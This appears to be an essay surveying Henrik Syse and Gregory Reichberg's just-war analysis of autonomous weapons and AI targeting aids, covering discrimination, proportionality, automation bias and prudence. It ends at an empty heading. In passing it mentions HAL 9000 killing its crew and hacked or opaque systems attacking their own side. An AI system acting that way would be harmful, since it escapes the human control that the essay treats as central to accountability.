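# Henrik Syse on just-war principles and autonomous weapons

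## Henrik Syse, the just-war tradition and autonomous weapons

Henrik Syse is a Norwegian philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) who writes on the ethics of war. In recent years he has also written on artificial intelligence in war, mostly with his PRIO colleague Gregory Reichberg. They examine how the moral rules on whom a soldier may kill, and how much destruction is too much, apply when software picks or recommends the target. Those rules come from the just-war tradition, which runs from antiquity to modern international law and deals with when people may go to war and how they may fight.

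Reichberg and Syse's main text on the subject is a 2021 chapter titled "Applying AI on the Battlefield". In it they survey other people's arguments for and against autonomous weapons, comment on some of them, and end with a case for virtue ethics, the approach that asks which traits of character a person needs to act well. They do not necessarily accept the arguments they survey. They also do not give a verdict under each of the traditional just-war criteria, and mostly leave the reader to match the arguments to the criteria.

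### Syse's career and *The Ethics of War*

Syse received his doctorate from the University of Oslo in 1997, joined PRIO the same year, and has worked there part-time ever since. According to PRIO, he was head of corporate governance from 2005 to 2007 at Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He taught part-time at the Norwegian Defence University College from 2009 to 2013 and sat on the Norwegian Nobel Committee from 2015 to 2020, the last four years as vice chair.

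Syse has edited work on military ethics for much longer than he has written about AI. The *Journal of Military Ethics* began in 2002, and PRIO lists both Syse and Reichberg as associate editors from the first issue. Syse became chief co-editor in 2009. The journal's *About this journal* page lists Martin Cook, who later wrote an article on AI with Syse, as co-editor from 2010 to 2017. More recently, James L. Cook of the US Air Force Academy has shared the post. Oslo Nye University College's undated staff page, *Henrik Syse*, still lists Syse as chief co-editor.

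Syse's best-known contribution to the just-war tradition is *The Ethics of War* (Reichberg, Syse and Begby, 2006), an anthology of writings by Plato, Augustine, Aquinas, Machiavelli, Grotius, Kant and many others, with introductions that set each text in its period. Francois Vreÿ (2006), reviewing the book for a South African military journal, counted fifty-eight texts in five chronological parts, from Thucydides to Kofi Annan. The editors organised the book around four questions. The first is whether people can take part in war at all without ruining their own moral character. The others are when a state may start a war, how soldiers may fight it, and how to secure peace afterwards. Fifteen years later, Syse and Reichberg were still asking a version of the first question, about soldiers who work with AI.

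The anthology's authors contradict each other and share no single theory of just war. Reichberg and colleagues print Erasmus under the heading "The Spurious 'Right to War'" and, two chapters later, Machiavelli under "War Is Just to Whom It Is Necessary". Their twentieth-century selections include Bertrand Russell on pacifism and then Elizabeth Anscombe on "The Moral Recklessness of Pacifism".

This matters for anyone who wants to apply the tradition to a new weapon. One could derive an answer from the principles of a single theory, but a tradition offers rules that many people came to share for different reasons, and people who share a rule can still apply it in opposite ways. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Hearts, minds and morals* (2007) notes that supporters of nuclear deterrence and opponents of any use of nuclear weapons appealed to the same criteria during the Cold War. The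 reviewer also concedes that people have too often offered a moral justification at the start of a war that later looked unjustified, which supports critics who find the criteria too general to guide anyone. The criteria will probably be no easier to apply to autonomous weapons.

The tradition in the book is also Western and largely Christian. Vreÿ calls this a possible bias but notes that the editors admit it. In 2014, Syse and Reichberg partly filled the gap with *Religion, War, and Ethics*, a sourcebook they edited with Nicole Hartwell, which covers several religious traditions.

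### The criteria

Writers on just war separate the rules for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules for conduct within it (*jus in bello*). The clear separation came fairly late, and a Times Higher Education reviewer traces its beginnings to Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Dominican theologian. Because the two sets of rules are separate, an army can violate the rules of conduct while fighting for a good cause, or follow them while fighting for a bad one.

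Discrimination, which lawyers tend to call distinction, belongs to the second set. Soldiers may target combatants but not civilians. A patrol may fire on a mortar crew at the edge of a village but not on the farmers who sell the crew bread, even if killing a few of them would cut off the food and shorten the fight.

Vitoria knew that attacks on military targets also kill people at whom nobody aimed. For those deaths he required a weighing, and this is proportionality: the harm an attacker foresees must not be excessive compared with the good or the military gain the attacker seeks. Suppose a single enemy truck stands against an inhabited apartment block, and the only weapon to hand is a bomb that will bring down both. The truck is a legitimate target. The pilot has no wish to hurt the residents, so the strike passes the test of discrimination. It is still wrong, because one truck is not worth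 a building full of people. (A similar weighing applies to the decision to go to war in the first place, with the whole war on one side of the scale.)

Right intention, like rightful authority and just cause, is a criterion for going to war that goes back at least to Augustine. It requires a state to fight for a just peace, not from hatred or a wish to dominate. In a 2023 essay for NTVA, the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences, Syse wrote that the right aim of war is always peaceful coexistence, and that nobody may wage war to create more enmity or as an excuse for spreading hatred. A country that drives an invader out of its border province has a just cause, but it loses its right intention if it then goes on shelling the invader's towns so that the people there will suffer as its own people did. Of the three criteria, right intention is the most awkward to apply in a debate about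 machines, because it concerns what goes on in the minds of those who fight.

Accountability is not on the classical lists of just-war criteria, but applying the criteria depends on it because rules of war are addressed to people. When a shell hits a school, calling the attack a breach of discrimination implies that a gunner, commander or planner broke the rule and can be made to answer for it. If there is no such person, it is hard to say who did wrong. In the 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse give their own view that AI is a tool without agency in the proper sense, even when it runs in autonomous mode, and that responsibility for any wrongdoing therefore goes back to the people who propose, design, operate or direct its use. This view leaves open which of those people are responsible and how to show it.

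### Degrees of autonomy

Armed forces have practical reasons for handing decisions to software. A remotely piloted drone occupies at least one operator and depends on a communications link that the enemy can disrupt. It also reacts at human speed, which is too slow against an incoming missile or a coordinated swarm of drones. Weapons vary widely in how much they leave to software, and Reichberg and Syse borrow two ways of describing this from *Army of None* (2018) by the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

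One way to distinguish autonomous weapons from others is to look at how the machine works. An automatic weapon, such as an improvised explosive device, responds to a simple threshold. An automated weapon, such as a precision-guided munition, follows more complex rules. A cruise missile that flies a programmed course is still automated, however elaborate the program. A weapon is autonomous when people set the goal and leave the choice of means to the machine. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli-made weapon that destroys radar installations within a given radius without anyone having picked them out in advance.

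Reichberg and Syse warn against reading too much into the word "autonomous". People tend to call a machine autonomous while its workings are obscure to them, then call it merely "automated" once they understand its logic. Reichberg and Syse think a machine almost certainly cannot have free will in the philosopher's sense, which is the ability to stand above one's reasons and not be compelled by any of them.

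The other way is to ask where the person stands in relation to the "killing loop":

- In the loop: the machine can detect and identify a target and propose an attack, but nothing happens until a person takes positive action.
- On the loop: the machine can observe, orient, decide and act by itself while a person watches and can veto the attack.
- Out of the loop: a person activates the machine, which then carries out its task without reporting back.

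The change from an operator "in the loop" to one "on the loop" is larger than it sounds, because an operator who freezes or looks away now lets the attack through instead of stopping it.

These are modes of operation, and one machine may have several. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the American Patriot missile system as an example. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently.

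A weapon's complexity and its autonomy do not always rise together. A landmine is a very simple weapon, yet nobody decides anything at the moment it kills. Blanchard and Bruun note that some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons, and that the main United Nations talks on the subject have mostly avoided treating AI as essential to the definition. Both positions are consistent with the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human decision once somebody has activated it. An objection to killing without a human decision therefore applies to landmines too, but an objection to the unpredictability of machine learning does not.

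### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Decision-support systems can also shape an attack without firing anything. They filter information, forecast what the enemy will do, or recommend targets and courses of action to a person who then decides. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons and decision support within a four-phase targeting cycle: setting the overall goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. Decision support can be used in any phase, though its use for setting the overall goals was still largely an aspiration when they wrote.

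Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in when people decide and how specifically. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance (this type of target, in this area, for this many hours), and the weapon applies that general decision to whatever it encounters. With decision support, a person makes each particular decision, but uses information that software has already sorted. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

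Keeping a person in the loop will sometimes be a solid safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can weaken it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can end up passively approving whatever the system recommends. Such a person is still formally in the loop, but their value as a safeguard depends on whether they have the time, information and confidence to say no.

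In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun cited reports of AI decision support in Israel's campaign in Gaza and in the Russia–Ukraine war. One Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen is at a particular place. Systems that draw up target lists reportedly look for people whose patterns of life resemble those of existing suspects. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a given target. Weapons that can engage without a person's approval are also in service, such as the Patriot in its auto-fire mode.

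### What Syse has written on AI

AI takes up a small corner of Syse's work. PRIO's *Henrik Syse*, the institute's bibliography, runs to 144 publications, many of them on free speech, religion and Norway after the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011. The writings on AI, in order, are these:

- 2021, with Reichberg: "Applying AI on the Battlefield: The Ethical Debates", in the volume *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*. Besides the survey of arguments it contains a list of questions for further research, among them how to keep soldiers from losing skills and virtues that they hand over to machines.
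- 2023, alone: "Kan krig være bærekraftig?" (Can war be sustainable?), the essay for NTVA. Syse treats the ethics of war as largely a matter of control over destructive forces, and sees two ways for AI to weaken it. People may give a system wider powers than they understand (his illustration is HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), or an enemy may corrupt the system from outside, as when a virus turns a swarm of drones in another direction.
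- 2023, with Martin Cook: Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, ask which virtues military education should cultivate as AI spreads. They put prudence, or practical wisdom, among the key ones and pair it with good storytelling, and they also discuss "explainable AI" and the role of fear.
- 2023, as co-editor: *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection that George R. Lucas Jr., Syse and others edited for the publisher Frontiers. The same year brought a chapter on AI in cyber operations, with Reichberg as lead author.
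- 2024, with Reichberg: Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, treat decision support and autonomous weapons side by side. The 2021 chapter had concentrated on weapons. The later one adds the problems of machine recommendations, including information overload and automation bias, and again closes with virtue ethics.

The Norwegian essay is the only piece Syse wrote alone, and in it he links AI to the just-war tradition most directly. In the other pieces, his thinking can rarely be distinguished from that of his co-authors, so the views in the two chapters with Reichberg are best taken as joint ones.

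The bibliography lists nothing by Syse on AI for 2025 or 2026. In those years he published on the ethics of peace negotiations and on security and freedom in a democracy under the rule of law. The attacks on Iran also prompted him to write a comment against preventive war, which PRIO published in June 2025. But PRIO lists him on a project about the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons that runs until June 2028.

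## Discrimination and proportionality

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine would follow the just-war rules better than a soldier does. In the 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse call these supporters optimists and their opponents pessimists. The two camps disagree mainly about what the technology will be able to do.

### The optimists' case

Soldiers under fire are afraid and angry, and some shoot people they should not. Software feels neither emotion, so optimists expect a properly programmed machine to follow the laws of war more strictly. To spare civilians, it can also take risks that nobody could fairly ask of a soldier, such as moving close to a doubtful target before firing. Reichberg and Syse also report the hope that robots would disable enemies instead of killing them. A soldier in a hurry may hit the torso when a wound to the foot would have been enough. A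 robot could aim precisely, and it could carry a range of weapons and choose the one that suits the situation.

Much of this comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010, gives six reasons to expect robots to outdo soldiers. They include a lack of emotion, no need for self-preservation, better sensors, faster pooling of information, and the chance that a robot working beside soldiers might report their crimes. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new information into a story one already believes. He says this habit probably played a part when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He does not mention the hope of disabling enemies instead of killing them in the article.

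Arkin's evidence about human troops comes mostly from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

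These figures set a low standard, but they are not evidence that a machine can meet it, and Arkin does not claim that they are. His list of "daunting problems" includes developing software that can tell combatants from non-combatants, which is most of what discrimination requires. Some of the causes of war crimes he lists, such as unclear orders and pressure from commanders for a high body count, would also remain, because robots would replace the riflemen but not the commanders.

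Reichberg and Syse credit the philosopher B. J. Strawser with the view that armed forces may have a duty to develop and use unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons if these are likely to reduce casualties and suffering. Strawser's own position, which the philosopher Erich Riesen quotes in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, was narrower. It rests on a "principle of unnecessary risk", under which a state should not expose its soldiers to a danger of death that it can avoid. So if a remotely piloted drone can do a just job about as well as a crewed aircraft, the state must send the drone. But Strawser found the objections to autonomous weapons strong enough to override the principle.

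Riesen argues that the duty does extend to autonomous weapons. He adds psychological harm and the burden of guilt to the risks from which a state should protect its soldiers, and argues that autonomous weapons would reduce both. But he limits this argument to machines that follow the laws of war at least as well as human-controlled systems do on average, a condition the pessimists doubt anyone can meet.

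### Telling fighters from civilians

In many present-day wars, uniforms are little help in telling fighters from civilians, because irregular fighters pose as civilians. Identifying them takes a feel for context. For example, Reichberg and Syse report that people readily see whether someone is angry or afraid, while machine intelligence "in its current form" largely cannot.

It would be unwise to rest a case against autonomous weapons on machines' failure to read faces. That was a claim about the software of 2021, and such claims quickly go out of date. Another assumption in the same chapter was that machine intelligence would remain highly specialised for the foreseeable future, but by 2025 researchers were testing general-purpose language models on military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a benchmark that compares the models' choices with the law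 on targeting.

A better argument for the pessimists is that reading emotions correctly would not identify a fighter. A farmer may be furious because soldiers have stopped him four times that day, and a suicide bomber may be calm. An observer has to know what people in that place normally do, and why this person might be doing something else. *Warfare* (2026) similarly describes the legal requirement as understanding context and being able to tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones.

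Pessimists also point to opacity. Large teams write the software for a weapon, no single programmer understands all of it, and parts of it can interact in ways that nobody tested. Machine learning makes the behaviour harder still to predict. A system that performs brilliantly in familiar conditions may fail absurdly in strange ones, and Reichberg and Syse mention large-scale attacks on one's own side as a possible result. (Hacking could produce the same result on purpose.)

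The pessimists predicted that soldiers would not trust such unreliable systems, so armed forces would avoid using them. This prediction has held up badly. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reports from war zones show armed forces increasingly using AI in decisions about force. Users can evidently trust a system well before it becomes predictable.

The problem of opacity can also be overstated. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in a German journal of military ethics, points out that assault dogs and soldiers are opaque too, yet both can be highly reliable. The essay rejects a single reliability score because a rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest jams more often in a sandy desert, though less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. It therefore makes sense to assess a weapon's reliability for a given task, place and user.

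The essay's most useful example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If someone fires it where both are present, it may well destroy the civilian transmitter. The missile has then worked as designed, and the fault lies with the person who used it there.

This answer is good for simple weapons but weaker for software that learns. The missile's user can state its limitation in one sentence, but nobody may know which combination of dust, clothing and camera angle will mislead an image classifier until it happens. The comparison with dogs is also imperfect, because a thousand copies of a program share the same fault, while one dog's bad habit stays with that dog.

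### Giving a machine rules

Reichberg and Syse, drawing on a 2008 report by Patrick Lin and colleagues, distinguish a less and a more ambitious way to build the rule against attacking civilians into a weapon. Under the first, *operational morality*, the designers foresee every situation and program the right response to each. Responsibility is clear because the machine only carries out their choices. But nobody can foresee everything that will happen on a battlefield, so outside very narrow settings a weapon would need *functional morality*, a built-in capacity to assess new situations and respond to the moral considerations in them.

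Engineers could try to build that capacity from the top down, by turning a moral theory into rules and the rules into an algorithm. But rules can conflict, as "protect civilians" and "do not fire on people who may be civilians" do when a man in ordinary clothes raises a rifle at a crowd. If both rules are absolute, the machine cannot act, and if they are only guidelines, it may do something the designers meant to forbid.

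Even a consistent set of rules is subject to what philosophers call the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying which features of a situation matter for applying the right rule. Reichberg and Syse borrow an example from Lin and colleagues, in which a robot with orders to prevent harm to human beings detects a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier. The rule is sound and the robot's camera may be working perfectly, but applying the rule correctly requires knowing what surgery is and recognizing its signs.

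They also cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983. An early-warning system indicated to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, that the United States had launched missiles, and it repeated the warning at its highest level of confidence. Petrov suspected a fault and called the operators of the ground-based radar, who had detected nothing. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a missile launch. The case fits the frame problem only loosely, because the system erred in perception, not in choosing a rule. But it shows that a system can assign its highest confidence to a false output, so it is risky to let a weapon fire whenever its confidence passes some threshold. Designers can copy Petrov's remedy of consulting a second source that does not share the first one's weakness.

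In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples instead of a complete list of rules, roughly as children are supposed to acquire good habits before they can explain them. Some writers hope that it could learn in this way to act as a virtuous soldier would. A hybrid would add explicit principles to check and explain what the machine has learned. Reichberg and Syse thought such technology was still far off, if it was feasible at all. They also report the deeper objection that good judgement in battle needs emotion and a well-ordered will, which no amount of training data provides.

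### Why one accuracy figure cannot settle discrimination

Figures for the accuracy of a machine's judgements can mislead. In an invented example, a system flags 90% of the fighters it observes and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. An army uses it first in a village where 50 fighters live among 1,000 civilians, and then in a stronghold with 500 fighters and 1,000 civilians.

| | Village | Stronghold |
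|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| Civilians flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 47% | 90% |
| People sorted correctly, out of everyone present | 95% | 93% |

The system is the same in both places, but in the village more than half of the people it flags are civilians, because there are so many more civilians to misidentify. A manufacturer might advertise the figure in the last row, which is slightly better in the village, even though acting on the flags there would be a disaster. The 90% figure for the stronghold doesn't make it acceptable to attack everyone flagged there either, since 50 of them are civilians.

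The example also favours the system. It assumes that error rates stay the same from place to place, which the essay on reliability standards gives good reason to doubt. And to work out what share of the flagged people are fighters, a commander needs to know roughly how many fighters are present, which in a counter-insurgency is often what the army is trying to find out.

In practice, a list like this often goes to a person who makes the decision. In the 2024 chapter, Reichberg and Syse name five problems with such recommendations: overfitting, classification, information overload, automation bias and automation complacency. Overfitting usually means that a system has learned accidental features of its training examples. A system trained only on fighters from one valley, for example, may learn to recognise the local headscarf. Classification errors put people in the wrong category, as with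 the 50 civilians in the table. Information overload can occur when an analyst has one afternoon to review 95 names, each with hours of video and phone records.

Automation bias can affect even an analyst who still checks the output, while a complacent analyst has stopped checking because the system has been right so far. The two settings in the example show how complacency could arise without laziness. An analyst who spends six months on the stronghold learns that nine flags in ten are correct. If the army then moves the analyst to the village, the same trust will get dozens of civilians killed. Lukas Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, regards this kind of abdication, in which commanders may let the systems become a pretext for giving up their own judgement, as the most pressing ethical risk of military AI.

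### Weighing deaths against military gain

The optimists expect machines to help with proportionality too. Robots can attack from closer range and with greater precision, which should mean fewer civilian deaths and less damage to the buildings and services civilians depend on. These gains affect only the harm an attack does, which a proportionality judgement weighs against the attack's expected benefit. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, complain that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. Precision is a property of a weapon that engineers can measure, for instance as a blast radius, whereas proportionality is a judgement about a particular use of the weapon in its context.

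Suppose the system has correctly flagged a fighter who is asleep in a house with a family of four, and any strike will kill them all. If he is a sentry whom his unit can replace within hours, the strike is plainly disproportionate. If he is the only person who can fire the rockets now pointing at a crowded city, many people would judge differently. The bomb, the house, the expected deaths and the classifier's output are the same in both cases. Someone has to judge how much the man's death would help the campaign, and the answer can change within the hour if his side offers a ceasefire.

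One option is to give the machine a limit on civilian harm. The 2025 benchmark takes its thresholds for acceptable harm from an American military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. Software can easily check whether an expected death toll exceeds a number, but a person has to choose the number, and a strike that stays below it can still waste lives. Riesen replies that people can make such judgements ahead of time, and that whether a machine can then carry them out reliably is an empirical question. He is right that nobody can settle this by reasoning alone. Still, judgements made ahead of time cover only the situations that people foresaw, which is also the limitation of operational morality.

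Human commanders also guess at the consequences of an attack, often badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Joseph Chapa argues that whenever armed forces can improve commanders' predictions of the good and harm an attack will do, they have a duty to do so. AI could help them meet this duty. But AI-enabled systems can have unforeseen effects, and Chapa concludes that armed forces must reduce this uncertainty as well.

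### Whether safer wars would be more frequent

Proportionality also applies to the decision to go to war, and here the pessimists use the optimists' main argument against them. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that leaders who want a war must persuade the public to accept the losses, above all the deaths of their own soldiers. If robots do the fighting, fewer of those soldiers die, and it becomes easier to take an unwilling nation to war. More frequent wars could then cancel out the lives saved in each one. If every war killed half as many people but leaders started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half.

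Blanchard and Taddeo think just-war theory is the wrong way to address this worry. Judging whether one war is proportionate is already hard, because it requires forecasting everything the war will destroy and achieve. Nobody can do this for an open-ended series of future wars, each of which affects the next. They treat Asaro's point about public opinion under a different criterion, last resort. They answer that a leader who goes to war before trying the alternatives does wrong whatever the weapons, so the temptation explains the wrongdoing but doesn't change the principle.

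This is convincing as a point about classification, but it does little to make Asaro's prediction less likely, and Blanchard and Taddeo say they do not rule the scenario out. Their example of Kosovo also supports him. NATO bombed from high altitude there to protect its own forces, and critics have said that this shifted too much of the danger onto civilians and that the war was not a last resort.

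Riesen replies that the objection applies equally to piloted drones and everything else that has made fighting safer for one side, so critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would be different. Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, goes further and argues that states could use them as an alternative to war, applying limited force to help avoid a larger conflict. That might happen, but the government attacked may not agree that the attack falls short of war.

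### Whether such machines need to kill

Wood had already found a different problem with the optimists' case in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020). Wood grants all their premises: the robot aims better and judges faster than any soldier, and it can wait before firing because no one dies if the enemy destroys it. Such a robot would seldom need to kill, because armies win by inflicting casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, including someone shot in the knee. Killing someone whom one could just as well have disabled is wrong. Wood thinks it is probably also illegal, because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

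Wood does not object to autonomous weapons that disable people. He quotes John Canning's description of a "dream machine" that takes the rifle out of an enemy's hands, saws it in half and gives the pieces back. When only killing will do, Wood would have the robot ask a human for permission, though the human could give this permission in general terms when a fight begins, so as not to slow the machine down. This concession considerably weakens his position, because a robot with general permission to use whatever force it judges appropriate is a lethal autonomous weapon for as long as the permission lasts.

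One reply to Wood is that the law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without first showing that each death is necessary. Wood answers that a robot is a weapon, not a soldier, and that the treaties restrict weapons more tightly in this respect. He admits he has no direct answer if lethal robots turn out to be more effective. In that case he relies on states' legal duty to review new weapons, which he thinks requires them to show that the extra killing brings a real military advantage.

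The argument also depends on a firmer line between lethal and non-lethal weapons than there is. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that lethality generally depends on how people use a thing, as with a household hammer, and prefers the phrase "designed to be less lethal". Wood accepts that a leg wound can kill, especially far from a hospital, and bases his argument on what the designers make the robot aim at.

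A stronger reply is that the optimists' premises need not all come true together. Recognising a fighter and hitting a running man in the knee at three hundred metres are separate skills, and engineers may well achieve the first long before the second. A wounded man can also still shoot the soldiers or civilians nearby, so more is at stake than the robot's own safety. A machine that discriminated better than soldiers but could stop an attacker only by firing at the chest would support much of Arkin's case, and Wood's argument has far less force against such a machine.

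## Right intention, human dignity and shared risk

Syse begins his discussion of right intention in the 2023 essay for NTVA with a famous passage from Augustine's *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, reprinted in the anthology *The Ethics of War*. On Syse's reading, the greatest evil of war is probably what it does to the human heart, more than the deaths and destruction. War makes people brutal and destructive and feeds *libido dominandi*, the urge to dominate others.

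Augustine is blunter than this summary suggests. He dismisses distress at the deaths of people "who will soon die in any case" as cowardice, and says the real evils are love of violence, revengeful cruelty, implacable enmity and lust for power. Few people today would agree with him about the deaths. Taken alone, his list would even favour robots, since a machine feels neither hatred nor pleasure in power, though the people who send it may feel both.

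Syse writes that the intention of peaceful coexistence is often war's first victim, even for the side with a just cause. His example is the Second World War, in which the side defending the rule of law ended up firebombing civilians and dropping nuclear weapons. He also gives a practical reason for keeping to the rules, which is that enemies who can show they did so will rebuild trust much faster afterwards.

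### Whose intention counts

Augustine gives the decision to go to war to the ruler. A soldier who obeys an unrighteous command may still be innocent, because obedience is his duty, so the ruler's intention matters most. In *War*, a question in his *Summa theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas requires an upright intention of "those who engage in the war", a phrase broad enough to include commanders and soldiers. He adds that a depraved intention can make a war impermissible even when the ruler has proper authority and a just cause.

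If AI is a tool without agency, as Reichberg and Syse hold, the machine has no intention to assess, and the criterion of right intention applies only to the people behind it. Suppose two commanders set identical weapons to attack fighters at a river crossing. One wants to stop an assault, while the other wants revenge for dead friends and would be sorry to see the fighters surrender. Only the second commander lacks right intention, even though the weapons do the same thing in both cases.

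So far, autonomous weapons pose no special problem, because the same is true of artillery. But they also remove the soldier who would have pulled the trigger. Reichberg and Syse's four "principled" objections to autonomous weapons all concern that soldier's absence, though the two do not discuss them under the heading of right intention. The objections appeal to prudence, emotion, human dignity and shared risk.

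Software can also affect a ruler's intentions. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers systems that would advise leaders on whether to use force. Renic argues that what a just peace is, and what sacrifices it justifies, are moral and political questions, and fears that leaders who rely on such systems will treat them as technical ones. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good system would have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country still fell apart. Leaders made that mistake without AI, and Renic's claim that AI would make this old failing worse is plausible but still a prediction.

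### The argument from prudence

The argument that machines cannot have prudence runs as follows in the 2021 chapter:

1. Battle is unpredictable. Weapons fail, buildings collapse, and the enemy has free will and may do something nobody expected.
2. No reasoning done beforehand can therefore settle what is right to do here and now.
3. A well-ordered will makes up for the missing knowledge. Someone who wants what is good will notice the features of a situation that matter morally and give them priority.
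4. A machine can imitate human thinking, but it has no will.
5. A machine therefore cannot have prudence, and is not a trustworthy substitute for a soldier.

Reichberg and Syse trace the disagreement to the Greeks. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge, and they see the attempt to program ethical behaviour as the latest version of that idea. Aristotle answered that knowledge alone is never enough. A soldier's intellect supplies the general truth that one must not intentionally harm non-combatants, while the will adds something closer to "I do not want to harm this person".

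Aquinas thought war needed its own kind of prudence. In *Whether military prudence should be reckoned a part of prudence*, he considers the objection that soldiering is an art, or skill. A skill can serve any purpose, and a locksmith can use his to break into a neighbour's house. Aquinas still placed command under prudence, because a commander must serve the common good and not just win. By this standard, software that planned brilliant campaigns would have skill but not prudence.

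Reichberg and Syse present the argument as one of several that opponents have made, but they probably accept it. They state much of it in their own voice, and they don't reply to it, although they do reply to the arguments about dignity and risk.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a machine is untrustworthy because it has no will. A smoke alarm does not care about the people asleep upstairs, yet it is more reliable than a watchman who loves them and dozes off. The defender of prudence can fairly answer that an alarm has one task in a familiar setting, and that battle is nothing like this. But the argument then depends on how well machines cope with unfamiliar situations, which people can test. Good will also has limits. It may make a soldier look harder at an approaching truck, but it does not enable him to know whether the truck carries explosives.

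The theologian Nigel Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that weapons cannot exercise prudence, but his reason is that computers understand context poorly and cannot depart from their instructions as Nelson did at Cape St Vincent in 1797, when he disobeyed his admiral's orders but kept to their spirit. Better software could remove this objection, whereas no improvement would give a machine a will in Reichberg and Syse's sense. Biggar does not infer a complete prohibition either. If the threat is grave enough, he thinks launching a fully autonomous weapon may be a proportionate risk, provided those who launch it have faced the worst that could happen and can bear it.

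### Emotion and mercy

Arkin counts the absence of emotion among a robot's advantages. Reichberg and Syse compare this with the Stoic view that emotion leads people astray. They report that others, including Johnson and Axinn, who wrote about the morality of autonomous robots in 2013, think emotion often corrects bad reasoning. On this view, a soldier who has absorbed an ideology or is used to obeying may still feel pity and refuse a wrongful order, while a machine reprogrammed to commit atrocities would have nothing in it that could resist.

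Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe a case from Ukraine in 2023. Drones had hunted Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, along his trench until he came out with his hands raised and pleaded for his life. The Ukrainian pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a short discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. A drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact said he felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy who had killed "our boys".

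The case shows that people can still feel pity over a video link, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow had doubted. But a machine that followed a rule against attacking people who surrender would also have saved Anitin, if it could recognise surrender, which is hard when the gesture may be a trick. And an army cannot recruit soldiers who feel pity but never the anger that, in Arkin's evidence, goes with mistreating civilians.

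The point about refusal is stronger when applied to a whole army. A ruler who wants a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, warn the victims or talk to a journalist. This is a weak safeguard, since armies have committed many atrocities despite it, but a ruler with bad intentions and an army of obedient machines would face even less resistance.

### Whether a right act needs a right motive

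Two soldiers might each hold fire when an enemy raises his hands, one out of pity and the other for fear of a court martial. The soldier who felt pity is the better person, but both did the right thing. If so, an act can be right without a good motive, and a machine's lack of motives does not by itself make its actions wrong.

Leonard Kahn (2022) adopts a test of this kind in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. An autonomous weapon meets Kahn's basic standard if it is "functionally isomorphic" with a responsible combatant, which means that it acts as such a person would, whatever happens inside it.

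Motives do matter for predicting what someone will do next. The frightened soldier may shoot the next prisoner if nobody is watching. This helps explain why Aquinas makes the justice of a whole war depend on intention. A war is a long series of choices, and a ruler who wants domination will sooner or later choose differently from one who wants peace, for instance by turning down a fair offer to end the fighting. With a machine, testing has to replace knowledge of character, and testers can only try the situations they think of. The prudence argument is therefore a good reason to distrust machines in unfamiliar situations, but it does not prove that they must act wrongly there.

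### Human dignity

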